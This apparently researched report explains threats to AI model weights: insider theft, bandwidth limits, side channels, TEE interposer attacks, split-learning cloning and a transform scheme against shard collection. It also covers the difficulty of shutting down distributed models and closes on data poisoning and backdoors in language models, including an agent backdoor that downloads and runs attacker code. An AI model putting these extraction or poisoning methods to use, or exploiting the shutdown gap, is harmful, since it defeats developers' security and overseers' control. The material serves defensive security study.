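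Insiders are harder to stop because they start with some of the access that an outsider has to steal. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who generally agreed that insiders were a major risk but disagreed sharply about how many people should be able to access the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Part of this disagreement goes away if people can use the weights without being able to read the file. Most researchers need to run the model, fine-tune it or inspect its activations, and a restricted program can do all of that for them without returning the weights. Companies can also require a second person to approve any direct access, so that bribing one employee is not enough to steal the weights.

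These measures protect only the copies a company knows about. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that laboratories sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own laptops. A thief who finds such a copy does not have to get past the server's defences.

### Why a slow connection protects a large file

RAND estimates that the weights of the largest models take up terabytes. Because the files are so large, a company can slow a thief by limiting egress, the flow of data out of the machines that hold the weights. Copying out one terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

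| Weights | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits (14 GB) | about 2 minutes | about 31 hours |
| BLOOM at 16 bits (352 GB) | about 47 minutes | about 33 days |
| 1 TB model | about 2.2 hours | about 93 days |

The limit protects small models much less. An attacker who can run programs on the machines that hold the weights can also shrink a large model before sending it out. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces accuracy somewhat but cuts the terabyte to 250 GB, which takes 23 days to send. A network limit does not stop someone from carrying out a disk, so the company has to control storage devices as well.

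Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025. *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes them as preliminary and mainly a way to detect theft, which would show up as unusual outbound traffic that security systems could then block. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, calls for hardware to enforce the limits, so that they still hold if the attacker controls the software and nobody notices the theft.

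RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought they would fail and cripple legitimate use. How well they work depends largely on how many people the model serves. A token of text is roughly 4 bytes, so 1 Mbit/s carries about 31,000 tokens a second, which is plenty for a research team. But the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba reached nearly 3 million requests a day. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, it alone would have needed about 1.1 Mbit/s. A public service needs a far higher limit, which makes a slow theft easier to hide in ordinary traffic.

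Thiergart and colleagues avoid this problem by designing for models that a laboratory uses internally, on a network with no outside connections. They state that the cap assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. To keep those outputs small, they suggest removing the model's reasoning before an answer crosses the boundary.

A tight bandwidth cap is hard to apply to a model spread over several sites. At GPT-3's width, one token's activations take up 24 KiB, so a 1 Mbit/s link between two stages would carry activations for only about five tokens a second. Training needs even more traffic. Thiergart and colleagues require each enclave that holds weights to sit in a single building and larger transfers to travel on encrypted disks. They concede that this may make training across distant sites infeasible, and suggest one speculative alternative, having couriers bring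 the sites' gradients together once a day.

### Which attackers the laboratories plan for

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers up to OC3. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Class | Who is in it | Some of what the matching level adds |
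|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on output, encryption of weights in use |
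| OC5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in production |

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Its experts agreed about the lower levels but not about the top two. Their opinions ranged from SL3 stopping every attacker to nothing seriously hindering an OC5 operation. A later RAND report on protecting research ideas says most leading developers "might already be implementing" that report's lower-level measures, but this is a guess about common practice, not the result of an audit.

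When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted its ASL-3 standard, with more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. Its policy, as quoted in the forum post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, also aims to protect against ordinary employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. This is close to RAND's SL3. As the post's title indicates, outsiders have disputed whether Anthropic meets its own standard, but they can't settle the matter without seeing its systems.

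ai.rud.is reports that in August 2026 Anthropic again put sophisticated insiders, and states with newly discovered chains of software flaws, out of scope. The company said that no leading developer, itself included, could stop these attackers, though this is only its own judgement of its competitors. It listed ten controls but redacted its caveats on six.

Version 3 of Anthropic's scaling policy names SL4 and recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds that Anthropic considers some of its old commitments sensible only if other companies match them. Thiergart and colleagues, whose work drew on security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI among others, aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. They start with buildings and chips, which take years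 to change.

### Copying a model from a phone

None of this helps once the company has shipped its weights to a customer. A phone's owner can copy a 2 GB model file from it in about a minute. A developer can encrypt the file, but the phone needs the key to decrypt it and run the model. An owner who controls the operating system can read the decrypted weights from memory once the app has loaded the model. Encryption therefore protects mainly against someone who has the file but not the running phone.

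*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on models that run on users' devices. About half of the proposed defences deal with model theft, compared with a quarter of the attack papers. Developers usually isolate the model either in software, such as a browser sandbox, or in protected hardware. According to the review, isolation makes an attack harder, but many studies have found ways around it.

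### What a device gives away while it computes

An attacker who can't read a machine's memory can still measure its side channels, which are physical traces of a computation, such as how long it takes or how much power it draws. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) names timing, power and electromagnetic emissions as the main side channels for devices outside a data centre. All three usually reveal a model's architecture well before they reveal any weights.

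An attacker can learn a model's size and shape from timing, but almost nothing about the billions of values in it. To write one token, an ordinary language model has to read all its weights from memory once. If a phone's memory can deliver 50 GB a second and the model writes 25 tokens a second, the weights can take up at most 50 / 25 = 2 GB. An attacker with finer measurements can also tell the layers apart, because a matrix three times as wide takes three times as many multiplications. A pattern of long and short steps that repeats 32 times suggests 32 similar blocks.

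To recover a weight, an attacker needs a signal that depends on its value. Simple chips draw slightly more power when the binary number they are handling contains more ones. Suppose the attacker wants to know whether a weight is 3 or 5 and can feed in known inputs. With input 5, the possible products are 15 and 25, which have four and three ones in binary. With input 11, they are 33 and 55, which have two and five. The chip will draw less power on the second input than on the first if the weight is 3, and more if it is 5. Measurements are noisy, so the attacker records the power over many inputs, predicts it for every possible value of the weight, and keeps the value whose predictions correlate best with the measurements.

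Reading weights with a probe is practical for a small network on a simple processor. The method scales badly because each weight needs its own statistical test. At one second per weight, 4 billion weights would take about 127 years. A phone's AI chip also performs many multiplications at once, which mixes their signals. An attacker who knows the architecture may not need to extract the weights, because they can use it to identify the public model from which a company built its private one.

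A standard defence is masking, which mixes random numbers into the calculation so that power use no longer follows the secret value. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a survey of AI on microcontrollers, the tiny processors in sensors and appliances, which found masking too demanding for these chips. They can still use simpler protections, such as hardware locks against reading out the memory. In data centres, the risk depends on who could get close enough to the hardware. RAND's experts disagreed widely about side channels, and its SL5 includes added noise and constant response times as countermeasures. Thiergart and colleagues want shielded racks.

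### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a hardware-protected area meant to hide code and data from whoever controls the rest of the machine. *Automated Repair of TEE Partitioning Issues via DSL-Guided and LLM-Assisted Patching* (2026) describes the intended guarantee that software outside the TEE, even a fully compromised operating system, can neither read nor change what is inside. Examples include ARM's TrustZone in phones and Intel's SGX in larger computers. In server designs, the processor also encrypts what the protected program writes to main memory, so someone who reads the memory chips sees only ciphertext.

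The owner of the weights needs a way to know that a distant machine has such an area and is running the right program in it. Remote attestation provides this in several steps. The processor computes a short fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. The owner checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it approved. If both match, the owner sends the key that decrypts the weights through a channel that ends inside the protected area. (The same signature can also support a claim that a machine computed honestly.)

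RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing, which runs a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), as the next big step in protecting weights, because encrypting weights on disk and in transit leaves them exposed while the model runs. In mid-2024, RAND considered the technology not yet ready for production. The main difficulty was that large models run on graphics processors and similar accelerators, while the established TEEs were in ordinary processors. The protected area has to include the accelerator, and all data passing between the two chips has to be encrypted.

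The slowdown from encryption depends on how often the weights have to cross that connection. If encryption limits the connection to 4 GB a second, a 14 GB model takes 3.5 seconds to load. If the model fits in the accelerator's memory, it can stay there, and only small inputs and outputs cross afterwards. If only half of it fits, the other 7 GB might have to cross again for every new token, taking 1.75 seconds each time. Very large models run on many accelerators at once, which adds encrypted traffic between them.

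Thiergart and colleagues still find gaps in current hardware. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the CPU, so a flaw there also puts the accelerator at risk. They prefer accelerators that control their own memory, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. They also warn that an attacker might combine several permitted operations to extract the weights. Attestation would not detect this, because the approved program would still be the one running.

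### The physical attacks of 2025

TEEs were built chiefly to resist hostile software. In 2025, two teams of researchers attacked the memory hardware instead, with TEE.fail and Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both attacks used an interposer, a small circuit board inserted between a memory module and its slot. The attacker has to open the machine to install it.

TEE.fail takes advantage of a shortcut in how current processors encrypt memory. The ciphertext depends on three things, the secret key, the address and the data:

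C = E_K(address, data)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the memory receives the same ciphertext twice. The attacker can't decrypt it but can see when a value changes and when an old one returns. For example, a program might work through a secret key bit by bit and change a stored number only when the bit is 1. An attacker watching that address sees the ciphertext change for each 1 and stay the same for each 0, and can recover the key without breaking the encryption.

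Battering RAM uses the interposer to redirect data, so that two addresses the processor treats as separate lead to the same physical location in memory. The attacker can then reach protected data through the second address, and the repeatable encryption again helps them extract secrets from it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a paper on assuring customers that their protected programs run in a real data centre, lists related work from the same period. This work includes WireTap, an interposer attack on the server version of SGX, and Heracles, a chosen-plaintext attack on AMD's SEV-SNP.

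The most valuable secret in such a machine may be the key that signs attestations. *Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) warned that flaws in TEEs can expose these keys along with users' data. Someone who obtains one can sign a false statement that an unprotected program is running inside a genuine TEE. A model owner who trusts the signature would then send the decryption key for the weights to the attacker. The attacker needs to compromise only one machine to get the signing key, and it can be a different machine from the one the owner intended to use.

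Memory encryption that never produced the same output twice would remove the common weakness. Intel's SGX for consumer computers achieved this by mixing in a value that changed with every write. Intel has discontinued it, partly because it was slow, and *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix. Manufacturers have also never promised protection against physical attacks like these, which Thiergart and colleagues note are excluded from the threat models for commercial AI accelerators.

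The exclusion of physical attacks is easier to accept in a guarded data centre, where an attacker has to get an interposer past the staff or recruit one of them, and where a TEE still protects against intruders who come in over the network. On a rented machine in an unknown building, or in a volunteer pipeline, the attacker may own the machine and be able to open it.

### Keeping only part of the model inside

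The protected areas on phones are usually too small or too slow for a whole language model, so some designs put only the most sensitive layers inside and run the rest on ordinary hardware. This splits the model within one device, and activations pass back and forth between the two parts.

Choosing which layers to hide is difficult because the exposed ones reveal so much of the model. Suppose a company fine-tunes a public model with 32 blocks and hides the last two. The phone's owner can read the other 30, about 94% of the blocks. The owner can then replace the hidden blocks with their public versions, which the company may have changed only slightly, and use distillation to train them on the real model's answers.

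The cut itself also leaks. If the protected part is a single matrix W, the ordinary hardware supplies its input x and receives its output y = Wx. Carlini and colleagues saw only the outputs of such a matrix and could recover it only up to an unknown factor, but here the phone's owner sees both sides. If W has 4,096 columns, the owner can take the inputs from 4,096 tokens as the columns of X and the outputs as the columns of Y, and compute

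W = Y X⁻¹

provided that the inputs are linearly independent. At 25 tokens a second, collecting them takes under three minutes. A complete block contains nonlinear steps, so no such formula exists for it, but every token still supplies an exact example on which to train a replacement.

Another design keeps the heavy multiplication outside the protected area and disguises the weights. The protected area might secretly multiply each row of W by its own number, so that the row (2, 4, −6) becomes (6, 12, −18), and undo the scaling afterwards. This takes little computation, but the scaled row still points in the same direction as the original. If the company started from a public model, the attacker can look for the public row that points in almost the same direction and estimate the scale from it. Mixing all the rows together with a secret matrix A would hide the directions better. But the protected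 area would then have to multiply every result by A⁻¹, which for a square W is as much work as computing Wx, so moving the multiplication outside would save it no work.

It is safer to expose only what is already public. If the company trained its changes as a LoRA adapter, the private part may be small enough for the protected area, while the public weights W stay outside. The activations then need a disguise, since the owner could otherwise solve for the adapter in the same way as for W. The protected area can add random numbers r to x before sending it out, and subtract Wr from what comes back, because

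W(x + r) − Wr = Wx

It then adds the adapter's contribution, carries out the nonlinear step and masks the result again for the next layer. The scheme needs values of Wr prepared in advance and a transfer across the cut for almost every matrix, which slows the model down. It also doesn't protect the weights of a company that trained its model from scratch, since none of them are public. Even where the scheme works, the phone's owner can still ask the model many questions, with no provider counting them, and train an imitation on the answers.

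## Theft when no device holds the whole model

Splitting a model protects its weights only as long as nobody has all the pieces. A participant who holds one stage can try to get the others by leaving and rejoining until they have held every stage, or by pooling weights with other participants. The participant can train substitutes for any stages they can't get, using the activations and gradients that pass between stages.

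### Collecting the stages one at a time

Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, calculate how long a patient attacker would need. Their pipeline has K stages, runs R copies of each, and assigns machines to stages at random. The attacker controls a share p of the machines, copies the weights of whatever stage they hold (a shard), then leaves and comes back under a new name. Security researchers call this pretence a Sybil attack. After n rounds of assignment, the chance that the attacker has held every stage is

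[1 − (1 − p)^(Rn)]^K

Suppose there are 20 stages with ten copies of each, and the attacker has 0.1% of the machines. The chance that the attacker has held every stage at least once is about 1 in 10,000 after 100 rounds, but 87% after 500. So splitting the model delays the theft without preventing it. Training offers some protection, because the weights keep changing and a shard from last month may not fit one from today. A finished model's weights don't change, so the attacker can collect its shards over any length of time.

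Colluders can pool their shards instead of waiting. In the formula, a group counts as one attacker with a larger p. A group that holds most of the stages can keep those stages fixed and train only the missing ones.

### Cloning the client's layers

The difficulty of training a substitute depends on what the attacker can see. A Petals user sees both what enters stage k and what leaves it. If the model were private, that user could train a substitute with weights θ̃_k to reduce

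‖f_k(h_(k−1); θ̃_k) − h_k‖²

Each token would then provide thousands of numbers to match, whereas distillation from text provides only the token. Split learning reveals less, because the server receives the output of the client's layers but not the private data that went in, and the client receives only the gradients that the server sends back.

Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021), in *UnSplit*, put the attacker on the server. Their server follows the protocol exactly, so the client has nothing to detect. It knows the architecture of the client's layers and receives the activations h_1 = f_1(x; θ_1), but knows neither the input x nor the weights θ_1. It starts with random guesses for both, x̃ and θ̃, and alternates between two adjustments. With θ̃ fixed, it changes x̃ to reduce

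mean of [f_1(x̃; θ̃) − h_1]² + λ · TV(x̃)

where TV, the total variation, is large for noisy images and so steers the guess towards smooth ones. Then it fixes x̃ and changes θ̃ to reduce the first term alone. On a personal computer, inverting one image took between one and five minutes.

A perfect match doesn't prove that the guesses are right. If a layer only multiplied its input by one weight and the result was 6, the weight could be 2 and the input 3, or the other way round. More layers allow more such combinations, which may be one reason the clones get worse as the client holds more of the network. The table gives the clones' accuracy, in per cent, on three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Each set has ten classes, so random guessing would score 10%.

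| Layers held by the client | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98 | 88 | 71 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 86.1 | 58.0 |
| 2 | 95.7 | 84.3 | 54.0 |
| 3 | 93.8 | 81.2 | 55.2 |
| 4 | 76.3 | 66.2 | 43.7 |
| 5 | 65.3 | 11.5 | 46.8 |
| 6 | 63.3 | 16.1 | 18.5 |

With up to three layers, the clones are nearly as accurate as the original on the two easier datasets, but on the photographs they lose 13 points even with a single layer. Erdoğan and colleagues also tested a defence that trains the client to make its activations less correlated with its inputs. It gave no protection against theft. On MNIST, the clone scored 98.5% and the defended client 97.4%.

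In U-shaped split learning, if the client keeps only one layer at the end, the server can work out the gradient that each possible label would have produced and pick the label whose gradient best matches the one it received. This recovered every label correctly in the *UnSplit* tests, and the server could then train its own last layer on those labels.

*UnSplit* requires the server to know the client's architecture. *PCAT*, a later USENIX Security Symposium paper, drops that requirement and attacks more complex client networks. Its abstract says that earlier attacks deteriorate dramatically at two layers, though *UnSplit*'s own MNIST figures suggest a milder decline.

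### Replacing the server's layers

A malicious client can also try to steal the server's part of the model. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the client has its own layers, knows the server's architecture, and receives gradients but no predictions. If the server had a single linear layer with output w·x, the gradient of that output with respect to x would be w, so one query would reveal the weights. With several layers this doesn't work, and the client has to train a substitute.

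In one version, the client has no real data. It picks a label such as "cat", starts from random noise, and uses the server's gradients to change the noise until the server's layers confidently classify it as a cat. It repeats this to build a training set. In another version, the client has 1,000 real images, 2% of the training data, and trains new layers on top of the ones it already holds. Li and colleagues tested both on VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier that scores 91.9% on CIFAR-10. They assumed that the model was only being fine-tuned, so the server's layers barely changed. The table gives the substitute's accuracy in per cent. The last column is for a client that trains a whole network from scratch on the same 1,000 images.

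| Layers held by the server | Crafted images only | Real images and the client's layers | Real images alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.6 | 92.1 | 49.6 |
| 5 | 83.5 | 90.8 | 49.6 |
| 8 | 35.5 | 70.3 | 49.6 |

The most successful attack here does not use the server's gradients. The client gets from 49.6% to 90.8% because the protocol gave it six layers, which made the server's remaining layers easy to replace. This risk comes mainly from where a company splits the model, rather than from gradients leaking weights.

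When the network was training from scratch, the crafted images did much worse, reaching 86% with two server layers and 36% with five. The server's weights kept changing, so the gradients the client had collected earlier no longer matched them. The fake queries also reduced the shared model's accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Theft also worked less well on harder tasks. On ImageNet, a much more varied collection of photographs, the substitute fell about 10 points short even when the server held only two layers.

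The server's owner could keep more layers and leave the client fewer, but the client's activations would then reveal more about its private images. According to the *UnSplit* results, the client's weights would also become easier to clone, so no position of the cut is best for both sides. Li and colleagues instead suggest penalising large weights in the client's layers during training, which makes those layers less useful to a thief. The weakest penalty they tried reduced the original model's accuracy to 90.4%.

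The *UnSplit* and VGG-11 results cover only small image classifiers, so they don't establish that someone with two of a language model's 32 blocks could train the other 30, which would contain billions of weights. Surveys of split learning also cover attacks on the clients' data more than theft of the weights. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) lists stealing a model's functionality as one way to reconstruct data. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025) sorts attacks into inversion, inference, backdoors and poisoning, with no class for model theft.

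### Shards that stop fitting together

Collecting the real stages is a greater threat to a large model than training substitutes, because it takes so few resources. Long and colleagues try to prevent it by periodically changing the weights so that the model's answers stay the same but stages collected before and after a change don't work together.

Take two linear layers with a cut between them, so that the output is W2W1x. Choose an invertible matrix T, replace W1 by TW1, and replace W2 by W2T⁻¹. The product does not change:

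(W2T⁻¹)(TW1) = W2W1

In a 2 × 2 example, [1 2; 0 1] denotes the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). The matrix T is a quarter turn, [0 −1; 1 0], and its inverse is [0 1; −1 0].

| | First stage | Second stage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | [1 2; 0 1] | [2 0; 1 1] | [2 4; 1 3] |
| After the change | [0 −1; 1 2] | [0 2; −1 1] | [2 4; 1 3] |
| Old first stage with new second stage | [1 2; 0 1] | [0 2; −1 1] | [0 2; −1 −1] |

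For the input (1, 1), the model gives (6, 4) both before and after the change. The mixture gives (2, −2).

In the real scheme, the holder of the first stage generates a random transform T and sends it to the holder of the next stage. Both multiply it into their weights, then delete it. The transforms accumulate, so after five changes the first stage's weights are T5T4T3T2T1W1. To join the original first stage to the second stage from time 5, an attacker would need the product T5T4T3T2T1, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix. Participants learn the transforms for the steps they take part in, so they can bridge two consecutive versions. New arrivals therefore wait two steps before they get a stage.

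A transformer also contains non-linear functions, and if T is applied before one, T's inverse generally cannot undo it afterward. The scheme avoids this by treating each component as VΦ(Ux), where U is the input weight matrix, Φ is any non-linear function, and V is the output weight matrix. It multiplies T into V and T's inverse into the next component's U, so every Φ receives the same input as it would without the transforms.

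Before applying the entry matrix, a modern transformer block uses RMSNorm to divide each row of activations by its root-mean-square size. A transform that stretches the row would change that size, so Long and colleagues add a matrix that cancels the transforms when the block computes it. The matrix starts as a secret random rotation, which doesn't affect the row's size but keeps the matrix's holder from simply reading the accumulated transforms from it.

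The scheme also puts a matrix on residual connections. A block computes x + F(x), but after a change x is in the coordinates of the incoming cut and F(x) is in those of the outgoing cut. The matrix, which equals T_out T_in⁻¹ after one change, translates x into the outgoing coordinates. Since it depends on both cuts, a stage fits only if the neighboring stages come from about the same time. According to the paper's analysis, an attacker who knows only consecutive transforms has to collect every stage within three consecutive steps.

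### Accuracy, overhead and the price of stitching

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 transforms to two small language models, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among. Perplexity changed by less than 0.01 with 32-bit weights. With 16-bit weights, rounding errors built up until the models were unusable, unless each machine kept a more precise copy of its weights on disk and applied the transforms to that copy.

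At the suggested rate of one transform every 30 seconds, 10,000 transforms cover about three and a half days of service. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the number of transforms, so it would be about 100 times larger after a year. For the precise copies, the bound would still be small, at around one part in 10,000.

The paper reports an overhead of 3% in latency, 0.1% in network traffic and 10% in graphics memory for the 1-billion-weight model. The extra memory holds the matrices for the normalisation steps and the bypasses. One change takes 0.05 seconds, which is under 0.2% of 30 seconds, so the 3% presumably includes a separate change for each layer or the extra multiplications. These figures come from simulations on a single machine, and real networks may behave differently.

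The training experiments used three sizes of GPT-2 and 1.9 billion tokens of text. Transforms that only rotate or reflect the activations left the results practically unchanged and added 1.6% to the training time. Training failed when the transforms also strongly stretched the activations. The scheme also restricts the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Adam, a popular optimiser, keeps a running average of squared gradients. Squaring removes the gradients' signs, so nobody can convert that average to the new coordinates. The tests used Muon instead.

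To estimate how useful stolen shards would be, Long and colleagues stitched together Llama layers from different times. The resulting model had a perplexity above 60,000, about the same as an untrained model. Fine-tuning it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a model to that level from scratch, and reaching 17 took about 80%.

That result comes from one method on one arrangement, and a thief might do better. The test put a mismatch between every pair of neighbouring layers, while a real stage would contain several layers that fit each other. Ordinary fine-tuning is also an indirect way to repair the model, because only the bridge matrices are missing. At Llama's width of 2,048, each matrix has about 4.2 million entries, compared with 1 billion weights in the model.

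Long and colleagues consider a model safe from most groups if copying it costs more than a tenth as much as the original training. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, so a tenth would be $7.8 million, which many companies could afford. At 60% of the training cost, a copy would cost about $47 million, and a thief with that much money could probably pay for the whole training run.

### Trust in the other participants

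The scheme assumes that most participants are honest, but its own formulas require far more than a bare majority. If an attacker's share of participants is p and each stage has R copies, the attacker's chance of holding all K stages within a window of three steps is [1 − (1 − p)^(3R)]^K. With 20 stages and ten copies of each, as before, this chance rises steeply with p.

| Attacker's share of the machines | Chance in one three-step window | Chance over 1,000 steps (about 8 hours) |
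|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | effectively zero | effectively zero |
| 1% | 2 in a trillion | 2 in a billion |
| 5% | 0.8% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 42% | effectively certain |

Long and colleagues expect attackers to hold 1% or less. They also propose leaving machines at the same stage and favouring those that have waited longest, which would make collection slower than in the table, where every step reshuffles the machines. However, such a network is designed to accept strangers, so one company with many rented machines could pass for a hundred participants unless the network detected it.

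The scheme requires participants to delete the transforms, though not old shards, and the paper describes no way to check that they do. Someone who stays at one stage and keeps every transform can calculate the bridge between any two times at both of that stage's cuts. Leaving machines at the same stage is meant to stop them from collecting other stages, but it also gives them longer to build that record. Protected hardware could enforce the deletion if its owner cannot break into it.

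A participant might also recover a bridge from activations. If the same input passes through a cut at two different times, the two sets of activations differ only by the bridge matrix. The participant can then solve for that matrix as a phone's owner can for a single protected layer, which takes 2,048 independent rows at a width of 2,048. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because the system sends data to random copies of the pipeline, so a participant is very unlikely to see the same input twice. That argument is reasonable for training data but much weaker for a public service, whose customers choose their own prompts and can repeat them. A stage holder who is also a customer would only have to wait until the repeated prompts reached their own machine.

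The paper does not cover distillation through the finished service. Splitting the model does not prevent this, because distillers can train their own model on the answers that a network sells to repay the people who trained the original.

### Shared ownership and the missing off switch

The idea of paying contributors comes from *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024). The largest models cost too much for volunteers. By Long's figures, the volunteer computing project Folding@home peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS (a measure of computing speed) in March 2020, while the processors that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 came to about 350 exaFLOPS. Payment can attract far more hardware. In 2022 Bitcoin mining drew about 17 gigawatts on average, some 70 times as much as Meta's processors would at full power, although Bitcoin's specialised machines could not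 train a language model.

Long therefore proposes that contributors earn credentials in proportion to the computation they provide. Anyone who wants to use the model needs credentials, and contributors can sell theirs. This only works if no participant can obtain all the weights. Anyone who did could run the model in an ordinary data centre more cheaply than the network can, and the credentials would lose their value. In 2024 Long set the standard that extracting a usable model must cost more than training one from scratch. The 60% in the later experiment does not meet that standard.

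Long argues that this arrangement would on balance reduce the risks of advanced AI. Small countries and companies could own part of a leading model, and its training data and methods would be public. Nobody could remove its safeguards privately, because every modification would need the consent of other participants. But shutting the model down would also need their consent. A few people at a company can order its servers switched off, while a distributed model keeps running as long as enough machines stay online. The machines' owners earn money by staying, and newcomers can earn it by replacing anyone who leaves. Long calls this the no-off problem and considers it the most serious long-term risk of his proposal.

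Long suggests that outsiders could stop a dangerous training run by joining it and sending bad gradients. This would work only if the network were poor at detecting false work, a weakness that would also let in ordinary saboteurs. If the checks were nearly perfect, he writes, the only remaining option might be physical, such as cutting communications. Bad gradients would also have no effect on a finished model, because its weights no longer change.

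Hiding the weights adds to the difficulty. Long and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their scheme prevents outsiders from inspecting or disabling the weights, and that it could help people run harmful services without fear of a shutdown. They recommend that a varied group of participants monitor the model and publish measurements of its behaviour.

However, a shutdown may not require everyone to leave. A pipeline stops when every copy of any one stage goes offline, which in the example means ten machines out of 200. The changing transforms would make the shutdown harder to reverse, since an old backup of that stage would no longer fit the other stages. But the network hides which machines hold which stage, so the authorities would have to find those ten before replacements copied the weights.

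## Backdoors in training data and downloaded models

An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor may write part of the training data, or publish a model or adapter for others to download. (Participants in joint training can also plant backdoors by sending malicious updates or tampering with the stage they hold.)

### Two losses at once

The attacker wants weights θ that keep two losses small at the same time:

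L(θ) = L_clean(θ) + λ L_trigger(θ)

L_clean measures how far the model's answers to ordinary inputs are from the correct ones. L_trigger measures how far its answers to inputs containing the trigger are from the ones the attacker wants, and λ sets how much L_trigger counts. An attacker who controls the training run can choose λ directly, while one who only supplies data influences it through the number of poisoned examples, because training adds up the loss over every example.

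Ordinary tests measure only L_clean, because the testers don't know the trigger and their questions don't contain it. Guessing the trigger won't help much either, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) first demonstrated the attack on modern neural networks in *BadNets*. They trained a model to recognise American traffic signs, and added training pictures of stop signs with a yellow square on them, labelled as speed limits. The backdoored model classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed limits. On clean pictures, it was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for a model without the backdoor, so a buyer who asked for 89% accuracy would have accepted it. Accuracy on real speed-limit signs did fall, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but that drop would not have led the buyer to the yellow square.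 The model also misclassified a real stop sign near the researchers' office after they stuck a Post-it note on it.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier experiments with poisoned web text assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is a lot of text. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

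A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary document, then the trigger, then random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it.

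The researchers measured this by the rise in perplexity, where a rise of 50 already meant visibly broken text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The attack did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Clean text dilutes the poisoned examples, but it almost never contains the trigger, so it doesn't teach the model to respond to the trigger differently. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

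These results show that a larger training set gives little protection by itself, but it doesn't follow that 250 web pages could take over a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour to teach, the leading models have far more than 13 billion weights, and the pretrained models in the study had not gone through the further training that turns such models into assistants.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more harmful behaviour and included that further training. The researchers built agents that write commands for a computer to run, and planted a backdoor that made them write a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn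 up naturally on a computer at that company. Poisoned data made up 0.1% of a training set of 100 billion tokens. The table gives the share of prompts that produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, after all training.

| Weights in the model | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

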